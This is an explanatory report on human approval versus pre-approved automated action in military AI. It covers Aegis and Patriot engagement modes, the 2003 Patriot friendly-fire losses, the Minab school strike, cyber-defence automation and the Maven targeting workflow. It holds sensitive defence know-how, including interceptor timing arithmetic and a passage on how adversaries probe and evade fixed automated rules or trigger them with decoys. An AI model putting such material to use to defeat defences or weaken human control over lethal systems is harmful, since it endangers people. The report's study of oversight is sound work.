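# Human approval and pre-approved automated action in AI-assisted intelligence and defence decisions

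## Two ways of putting human judgment into a machine-assisted decision

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use software to detect threats, pick out possible targets, summarise intelligence and propose responses. Much of this software consists of decision support systems, which analyse data and offer detections, rankings or recommendations. With case-by-case approval, a person accepts or rejects each recommendation after the system produces it. Other software carries out pre-approved actions by itself, such as firing an interceptor, which people have authorised beforehand for all cases that meet stated conditions. Much of the argument over military AI concerns which decisions suit which arrangement, and whether the person who approves or supervises has any real effect on the result.

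### A missile and a building

Suppose an anti-ship missile, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, comes over a warship's radar horizon 30 kilometres away. It will hit in about 100 seconds, and the ship's interceptors need part of that time to reach it. An officer who had to identify the object, consult a superior and then approve each shot might well run out of time. Navies therefore equip some ships with defences that can fire automatically at any tracked object whose speed, height and heading meet set criteria. People exercise their judgment beforehand, when they decide what a hostile object looks like, how much error to tolerate, and when a captain may switch on the automatic mode.

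Suppose that software compares satellite images, finds vehicles and antennas around a building, labels it a headquarters and puts it on a ranked list of targets. Because the building cannot move, there is time for an analyst to check older images or ask for a second source, for a lawyer to object, and for a commander to approve or refuse the strike. In this case, people exercise much of their judgment after the software produces its answer.

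People can hold the final decision and still approve a catastrophic error, as the strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows. On 28 February 2026 two American missiles hit the school, which stood on land that had been part of a military compound. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Accounts of the software's role conflict. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others who blamed the people who build target lists, and who thought the compound had probably been on such a list since well before the war. Officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that overreliance on AI was one of several causes. The Pentagon has not released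 its report, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nobody has shown that a machine chose the school by itself. It also reports the American regional commander's statement that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Minab is therefore not a clear example of software nominating a target.

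### Before, during and after

People can exercise judgment before an event by writing a rule, during it by approving or vetoing an action, and afterwards by auditing what happened. Both cases allow all three, but they differ in how much they rely on each. The warship's officers may have a few seconds to hold fire, and engineers can study the recordings later and change the criteria. In the building case, people chose the software's training images and set the confidence threshold for listing a site long before the strike.

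People disagree about whether a rule written in advance counts as human control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that it can. He says people can control a system as its designers and testers, as its operators, and as its supervisors, and that less involvement in one role requires more in another. A gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds may run without an operator's input, but in his view it still applies the judgment of the engineers who decided what counts as a threat. He also imagines a supervisor who cannot follow each drone in a swarm but sees what the swarm does and corrects it when some drones depart from her intent.

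DiNapoli reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross is unsure whether human control at the design and deployment stages can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks a target. Much depends on how closely the event resembles the cases that people tested. Mortar rounds follow much the same physics everywhere, so a rule about them has a fair chance of holding. A rule for recognising headquarters buildings may be less reliable, because sites change use and the people who write it may not foresee every way a record can go out of date.

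Audit has a different limitation because it cannot undo a strike. It can only improve later decisions, and only if the findings reach the people who write rules and approve targets. In the Minab case, an investigator submitted the inquiry in April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and the military command responsible for the war was still reviewing it in late June.

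### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements describe a person's position relative to a "loop", one cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that the supervisor may have only a limited time to veto the action. With a human out of the loop, the machine completes the cycle without human involvement or oversight. Case-by-case approval puts a person in the loop, while a pre-approved action can run with a person on the loop or out of it.

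These terms are useful, and this report uses them, but they mislead in several ways. First, whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects an obstacle ahead. The driver, who steers and sets the speed, is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but the same driver is on the loop if it is only the regulation of speed and distance.

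A more serious problem is that the labels record that a person is present but not what that person knows. Years before the Minab strike, in 2019 by one account, an analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the United States develops targets. The Los Angeles Times reported that people reviewed the building several more times over the following years and nobody updated the database. Each of those reviewers would count as a human in the loop. Albergotti adds that reviewers who lacked older images for comparison would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. More reviewers with the same record would probably have reached the same conclusion.

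The labels also do not show how long the person has to decide. An operator of the rocket-defence gun may certify a target by pressing a button, which formally puts him in the loop. But he can have so little time that some critics, DiNapoli reports, class such operators as out of the loop.

It also matters whether the person can refuse. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either at the point of decision or through authority over its design. This requires much more than having a person present. An analyst may have the formal power to reject a target but have no independent source to check the machine's output against, or work under a commander who treats each rejection as a delay. Bode warns that a person placed only at the end of the process risks being ornamental.

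The labels also draw attention away from earlier choices. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Control had passed unintentionally from one steering station to another, and the crew became confused about who was steering. DiNapoli uses the accident to show how people blame those nearest the event, even when designers had made failure likely.

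He would replace the loop terms with "meaningful human control", which he takes to require that a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. That standard is contested, and states have not agreed on a definition. One can still use the loop terms to describe roughly who acts first, provided one also asks what the person knows, how long they have to decide and whether they can say no.

### Four stages that a machine can take over

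Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a more detailed scheme that divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can set each function separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

The scale for the choosing stage has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. A human in the loop corresponds to level 5 and a human on the loop to level 6, so the two are one step apart on a scale that covers only one of the four functions.

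Applied to the two cases, the scheme shows how many functions are automated, which the loop labels do not. Once the captain enables the automatic mode, the ship's defences perform all four functions by machine. In the system that nominates buildings, a commander makes the choice, but software has already gathered and sorted the images and judged what they show. If the commander approves, a cruise missile will fly itself to the coordinates. Three of the four functions may therefore be highly automated in a process that people describe as having a human in the loop.

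DiNapoli describes how the US Army tested such a chain at Project Convergence 2020, a demonstration of new military technology. A ground station called TITAN compiled data from many sources. A program called Prometheus used that data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and another system, FIRESTORM, paired targets with weapons. Each of the three does part of the work leading up to an attack, though none is itself a weapon.

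A person who approves the last step therefore works with material the earlier steps have shaped. The reviewer of a ranked list sees the sites the software included and may never learn what it left out. Annett and Giordano argue that early uses of such software in surveillance work have already narrowed the options people perceive before any review begins. They report no measurements, so this is better treated as a plausible mechanism than as a finding. Reviewers may also suffer from automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of advice, more than the machine's reliability warrants.

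This does not mean that analysis should stay manual. Albergotti argues that a machine would have been unlikely to miss the signs at Minab, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. His sources described software that compares images pixel by pixel, but a target usually went to it only after a human reviewer had noticed something odd. If that is right, the software could not catch what reviewers missed. Running the comparison on every target would have automated more of the analysis and, quite possibly, given the people deciding better information.

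### Where these decisions sit

Intelligence agencies commonly describe their work as a cycle. A commander or minister states what they need to know, and collectors gather images, intercepted signals or human reports. Specialists process this material, for example by translating it, and analysts work out what it means. The agency sends the result to those who asked, whose further questions start another round. Machines can help at any of these points. At Minab, the failure reportedly came in passing information on, when an analyst's observation of the change never reached the people who needed it.

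The targeting cycle turns such intelligence into military action. American joint doctrine, in the 2013 edition that DiNapoli summarises, has six steps:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance.
2. Staff develop targets.
3. Staff analyse which capabilities suit each target.
4. The commander decides.
5. Forces carry out the mission.
6. Staff assess the results.

This is the process for deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance. For dynamic targets, which are identified too late for this process, forces use a quicker sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Former officials told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

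Decisions also differ in level. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether to fire at a missile or hit a building. Operational decisions concern how to combine many engagements into a campaign, such as which kinds of target to attack first and how fast. Strategic decisions concern national aims, including whether to fight at all. Choices at the higher levels set the conditions for the lower ones. For example, in late February 2026 the US administration demanded an overwhelming aerial assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order compressed the time for finalising targets.

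### Time pressure and stakes are separate things

People often speak of "critical" decisions as if urgent and grave meant the same. The two vary independently.

| | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Seconds or minutes** | Turning a drone's camera to follow a vehicle that is about to leave the picture | Intercepting a missile that is closing on a ship |
| **Hours or longer** | Ranking routine documents for an analyst to read next week | Striking a building that software has nominated from imagery |

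The cases in the left-hand column are comparatively easy. If the camera follows the wrong vehicle, the operator loses some footage, so there is little risk in letting the machine act at once. Either arrangement works for the documents, and periodically checking what the software ranked low may be more useful than approving each ranking. The cases in the right-hand column are harder because high stakes are a reason to want a person's judgment on the particular case, but a very short deadline may leave that person unable to exercise any.

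The source of the deadline therefore matters. The missile's speed sets the ship's deadline, and headquarters cannot extend it, whereas the deadline for striking a building is usually a choice. Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means striking one every 86 seconds on average. This is the rate of attack, not the time spent reviewing each target, because many teams can work in parallel and from lists prepared earlier. Such a schedule can still push a decision from the bottom row of the table towards the top, even though nothing about the target requires it. Unlike the ship's captain, a commander in that position can gain time by striking fewer buildings on the first day.

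Delay also has different consequences in the two cases. If the ship holds fire against a real missile, its crew may die, and if it fires at an airliner, the passengers will die. There is no time for a second look, so people have to decide in advance how to weigh one error against the other. If the target is a fixed building that poses no immediate danger to anyone, waiting a day may lose some military advantage, but a mistaken strike can't be undone. That is a reason to require approval by default and to hold off when there is doubt, though a weaker one if something is about to be launched from the building.

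## How pre-approved automated responses work

When a ship's officers decide in advance what to shoot at, the decision has to be in a form that a computer can apply. Many American warships carry Aegis, which links a radar, computers and weapons. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a total system "from detection to kill". Aegis crews work with doctrine statements, which are stored rules that each list some conditions and the action Aegis should take when a target meets them.

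### From a rule to a shot

A hypothetical, much simplified rule might tell the system to fire, during the next four hours, at any object east of the ship that is within 40 kilometres, below 100 metres, faster than 240 metres a second, heading for the ship and not replying when asked to identify itself. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so the speed condition would not exclude them, but the height limit would. A friendly fighter returning low and fast could meet every condition except the last, so only its radio reply would stop the system from firing on it.

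"Identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment receives a coded query and sends back a coded reply. A missing reply is weak evidence of hostility, since the equipment may be broken or its codes out of date.

Several groups write parts of such a rule. Engineers program what an incoming missile looks like on radar. Commanders issue rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. They also issue airspace orders, which set the routes and heights friendly pilots must fly. The crew then enters the local settings. A US Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes this as the manual insertion of doctrine to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. The captain, or an officer acting for the captain, decides when to switch the rule on.

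*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how an Aegis crew can choose how much of its work to automate. At the most manual setting, an operator examines each track (the system's running record of one detected object) and labels it friendly, unknown or hostile. One kind of doctrine automatically sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries within a chosen area. Another assigns identities based on location, speed, course and IFF. A third, called Drop-Track, removes tracks that look like clutter, such as weather. Its mistakes are hard to catch because the removed tracks no longer appear on the display. Under Auto SM doctrine, Aegis identifies threatening targets but leaves firing to the crew. Under Auto-Special, it fires at any target that meets the set parameters unless someone stops it.

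Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, is the last defence against a missile that gets past the interceptors. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, lists it as part of the Aegis combat system. In automatic mode, the gun searches for targets, tracks them and fires without a further command. A crew can also set it to track a target and wait for someone to press the firing button.

### How many seconds a person has

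Suppose the ship in the earlier example detects the missile a little late, at 25 kilometres. The missile arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 28 seconds at 900. The interceptor's flight takes part of that time. For illustration, suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and the ship wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to cover that distance, while the slower missile travels 1.5 kilometres and the faster one 4.5. The ship must therefore fire before the slower missile comes within 6.5 kilometres or the faster one within 9.5.

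| Seconds after detection at 25 km | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile hits the ship | 83 | 28 |
| Last moment to launch one interceptor | 62 | 17 |
| Last moment to launch a first interceptor and still have time for a second | 49 | None |

The bottom row assumes that the crew spends 5 seconds checking whether the first shot missed. An interceptor launched at the instant of detection meets the faster missile after 13 seconds, so the crew finishes checking 18 seconds after detection, which is too late for another shot. An officer who needs 20 seconds to consult a superior can still act against the slower missile with about 40 seconds to spare, but has already lost the chance to stop the faster one. Tracking and classification also take up some of this time.

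A gun that opens fire at 2 kilometres has even less time, with under 7 seconds against the slower missile and just over 2 against the faster one. Nobody can usefully approve shots that quickly, so the crew instead decides whether to leave the gun in automatic mode.

The same arithmetic limits the time for a veto. If the system fires as soon as it classifies a target, the supervisor can object only while the interceptor is in flight, which is at most 19 seconds against the slower missile here and 13 seconds against the faster one. The veto also works only if the crew can abort the interceptor in flight. An engagement may also end because the target turns away and no longer meets the conditions.

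After an automated response, people can correct the rule behind it only if the system recorded enough data. Investigators need the radar track, the identification friend or foe (IFF) queries and replies, the active mode, the settings in force and the time of each order, but they don't always get them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the performance of the Army's Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found that there were often too few data to establish exactly why Patriot had been involved in friendly-fire incidents.

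### Patriot's two modes

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, it won't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley (2017) describes the system in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience with it and similar weapons, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the Army.

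Patriot inherited the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to operate at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would tolerate a very high risk of error. Patriot operates lower, where the sky is more cluttered and friendly aircraft fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because operators could not keep up with each step of an engagement against ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, the Army's success in that war left it complacent about automatic operation, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues report, the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default.

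Hawley's main criticism of the design is that the automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing. It gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once the machine had begun it.

Patriot's task in Iraq in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The first friendly-fire loss happened when a battery fired under this self-defence exception.

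### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that several faults had coincided.

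Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its failure to answer an IFF query. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a jet descending towards a Kuwaiti airfield fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

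The Tornado did not respond to IFF queries because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The equipment had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both types.

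The battery's crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The return procedures for aircraft did not account for the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire, so the Tornado flew into danger even though it followed the published speeds and heights.

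The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming at them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and hit the Tornado from 25 kilometres away. The separate American investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that they had followed existing procedures.

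The Tornado shootdown is therefore a poor example of a machine firing by itself. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification. The British account, in which the crew had a minute to decide, fits that description. The rule written in advance had already misclassified the aircraft as a missile, and the operator had almost no independent way to discover the error.

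### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Batteries improvised a safeguard, which contributed to the next death. They stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. Riggs (2004) investigated his death for a Texas television station in *Blue On Blue*. According to Hawley, the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first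 available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed target, found no missile, and locked on to White's F/A-18 instead.

The Washington Post (2004), however, reported Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley wrote in the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that Patriot misclassified the aircraft. In his later version, the false track came first and the jet happened to be nearby. If the later version is right, better identification of aircraft might not have helped, because the system was tracking something that wasn't there.

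An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he isn't a neutral witness to what it should have known. However, the official inquiries largely agree with him about training. The Army's own board criticised Patriot instruction for teaching rote drills at the expense of critical thinking.

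### What the inquiries changed

The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight with confirmed success and one with probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. Some 60 Patriot units were monitoring the airspace, so they had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes. Those mistakes would be two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, which is the share that American Patriot units got wrong.

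The board concluded that the protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not these conditions. It recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended creating safe return corridors for aircraft and repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years. It observed that a battery could be "very much alone" because data did not flow reliably between Patriot and other air-defence systems. The British recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a ground or air authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

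During the war itself, according to Hawley, the Air Force used a blunter remedy. It had operational control of Patriot and withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. He notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for such a request, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action. The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. In 2017 the Air Force still held that authority.

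The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, this gives crews what they had wanted from putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The control replaces pre-approval with case-by-case approval, which adds delay.

New training scenarios reproduce the 2003 errors, and instructors teach crews to question the computer's classification. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests that departed from the script, crews still made similar mistakes. Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot losses as one of four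 cases for a theory that flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software contribute to accidents.

The Navy leaves more of the identification to people. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and a 1991 training manual warns them that IFF may malfunction. But the manual also tells them to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it hasn't given the correct reply, which is much the same rule that led to the Tornado being shot down. The Navy has still had disasters. The USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and in December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F returning to its carrier and narrowly missed another. Both aviators survived. The Navy blamed poor integrated training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion in the carrier group, according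 to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The findings don't state which Aegis mode was active, so outsiders can't tell whether a person or a stored rule triggered the launch.

In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of a counter-drone memo. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says the memo is meant to speed up approvals for buying and fielding equipment, and reports no change in who may authorise an engagement. The memo may still affect how those people decide, because it instructs senior officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a central task force. Someone who refuses a request therefore has to defend that decision, and Vincent mentions no corresponding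 record of the risks of acting.

### Automated responses in cyber defence

Software that protects computer networks follows the same sequence. A security company writes the part of the rule that recognises an attack, and the organisation's own staff set thresholds and exemptions. One rule might disconnect any office laptop that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, as ransomware does, but only alert an analyst if the machine controls a power supply. Other rules block network addresses that send malicious traffic, or revoke credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, that appear to be stolen.

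An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief argues for letting such software act without waiting for approval. It cites an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell to a year in about 2021 and to a month in 2025, then fell below a week and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects an average of one minute by 2028. On this argument, a defender who waits for a person to review each repair may be too slow to stop an attacker who acts without human review.

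These figures are most relevant to patching, the repair of known flaws. They don't show how long a defender has to isolate a computer or revoke a password once an intruder is inside a network. A defender may have minutes to respond to ransomware, whereas a patient spy may stay for months. The essay accepts human decisions for routine work and calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

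| Automatic action | How people undo it | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a computer | Reconnect it | Whatever the machine should have done in the meantime |
| Blocking an address | Remove the block | Messages that did not arrive, including those of innocent users who share the address |
| Revoking a credential | Issue a new one | Working time, for the user and for any program that relied on it |
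| Firing an interceptor | Abort it in flight, where the system allows this | The interceptor, and the lives of anyone it hits |

The cyber actions are easier to reverse one at a time than in bulk. In April 2010 a faulty update led McAfee's antivirus software to mistake an essential Windows file for a virus. The software quarantined the file automatically, and Windows XP computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but many of the machines could no longer reach the network, so staff had to repair them by hand.

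Limits on scale can reduce this danger. A rule might let the software isolate up to ten computers by itself and require a person's approval for any more. If an action is reversible, the software can also act first and have a person review it soon afterwards. For example, it can cut off a laptop at once, and an analyst can decide within the hour whether to keep it offline. A missile crew can't rely on later review in this way, because an interception can't be undone.

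### How rules written in advance fail

The most common weakness of pre-approved responses is that they can mishandle cases their author did not foresee. Engineers call automation brittle when it works well within the conditions they expected and fails suddenly outside them. Patriot's criteria could not distinguish a descending Tornado jet with a dead transponder from a missile. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend that a system warn its operators when conditions drift from normal and hand back control in stages before it fails. They also favour requiring human consent for actions unless there is almost no time. These are design proposals without test results to show how well they work. A warning also depends on the software detecting that something is unusual, and the Tornado's track fitted Patriot's criteria for a missile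 well.

Adversaries can exploit a rule once they learn or guess its conditions. They may design an attack to narrowly avoid meeting those conditions, for example by flying more slowly than the threshold or imitating a civilian flight path. They may also trigger the response with something harmless. Cheap decoys can draw expensive interceptors, and an intruder who deliberately enters wrong passwords can make security software lock all staff out of their accounts. A fixed rule is especially vulnerable because it responds the same way every time, so an attacker can learn its conditions by probing it. Keeping the thresholds secret and changing them helps, although frequent changes make it harder for the crew to remember what the system will do.

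Hawley attributes the F/A-18 pilot's death to confusion over which mode was active. Such confusion can arise without carelessness, because the same words, "bring your launchers to ready", are a harmless preparation in one mode and an order to fire in another. Aegis crews can activate identification doctrines separately or together, which gives them finer control than Patriot's automatic mode did but also more combinations to track. A display that shows what the system will do next if nobody intervenes would be more useful here than one that shows only the name of the mode.

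Rules also become outdated as conditions change. Patriot entered the 2003 war with an engagement logic adapted from a nuclear defence system and a protocol suited to heavy missile attacks. It then had to operate among many friendly aircraft, which made it more dangerous even without a software change. Similarly, IFF codes expire, airliners change routes, and an office adopts a backup program that encrypts files as fast as ransomware does. An expiry date forces someone to review a rule, but it also creates a risk that protection will lapse during an attack.

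Two automated systems can also trigger each other. The third Patriot incident of 2003 came close to this when a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. If software on the aircraft had attacked the radar automatically, and Patriot had treated the incoming weapon as proof that the aircraft was hostile, each system would have confirmed the other's mistake within seconds. A similar exchange could occur in a computer network when one organisation's software scans a partner's machines for signs of infection. The partner's software might classify the scan as an attack and block the sender, and the first system might then treat the lost connection as a sign of compromise and revoke the partner's credentials. Testing either system alone would not reveal the problem,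 because each would be applying its own rule correctly.

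## How analyst and commander approval works

Armed forces usually approve attacks on land targets case by case, with several people considering each recommendation in turn. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a decision support system built for the Pentagon by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system's screens and data in detail. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January.

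### From a satellite image to a nomination

An analyst might receive a satellite picture, taken at six in the morning, of a truck parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. The truck could be an ordinary lorry or a missile launcher. The picture can't show how busy the street becomes at eight. The analyst didn't choose the hour or the angle, but can ask for another pass if nobody else needs the satellite more.

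Software usually searches images before any person does, because there are too many for people to search. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded video that nobody watched. Software therefore often screens material that no person would otherwise have examined.

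The software compares shapes in the image with examples from its training and scores each match. If a truck's score is high enough, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the force must not strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The analyst can compare the box with the image underneath. A second truck that scored just below the threshold gets no box, so the analyst will find it only by searching the rest of the image.

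Small display choices can determine what an analyst is able to check. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Hendrix about its first trials in Somalia. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. The developers also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a coloured blob, which could hide anything carried on one shoulder. More than half the detections were wrong at that stage, according to Lawfare's account of the book, although the software once detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

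Software can correctly detect a vehicle but leave open the most important question of who is inside and where they are going. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, describes an example from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

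The next step, fusion, combines the image with other intelligence. In the example, the truck becomes a symbol on a map, linked to a radar image, an intercepted phone call and an informant's report. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, according to CSIS. The analyst sees one symbol and may not notice that the informant's report is three months old, or that the call's translator was unsure of a place name.

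An analyst can open only the underlying reports that he or she has clearance to read. Probasco (2024) notes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance. This protects secret sources, but two people reviewing the same truck may see different evidence. Counting sources can also mislead, because a report from an allied agency may look like independent confirmation of the informant's story when both agencies spoke to the same informant.

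A user then nominates the truck as a possible target. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user selects a detection on the map and moves it into a queue for decision-makers. Everyone further along the chain works only from this queue.

### From a nomination to a strike

Analysts validate a nomination before it goes further. They see the boxed image, its label and the linked reports. The most useful checks draw on evidence not used in the original detection, such as older photographs of the warehouse, a business directory or footage from a drone sent to watch the site. A second look at the same blurred image is a weaker check, because whatever misled the software may also mislead the analyst.

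Staff also estimate how many civilians the strike could harm. CSIS doesn't describe how this step works inside Maven, but *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) sets out the Pentagon's general method. The method has five levels, from checking whether the target is valid to estimating casualties. Staff consider how far the weapon's effects reach, how strong the nearby buildings are, and how many people are usually in such buildings by day and by night.

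The officer reviewing the result sees a radius on a map and perhaps an expected number of casualties. The calculation has already reduced each building to a category. If the database lists a school as a barracks, as an outdated record may have done at Minab, the estimate will leave out the children even if staff calculate correctly. To catch such an error, the officer can look for playgrounds or traffic in recent images, check the list of protected sites, and ask for surveillance of who comes and goes.

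A military lawyer then advises whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The lawyer usually works from a file others have prepared and can test its reasoning more easily than its facts. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*) that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A lawyer can't judge that beforehand if the people who prepared the file wrote "missile launcher" without noting that software supplied the label, or how well the software identifies trucks under trees.

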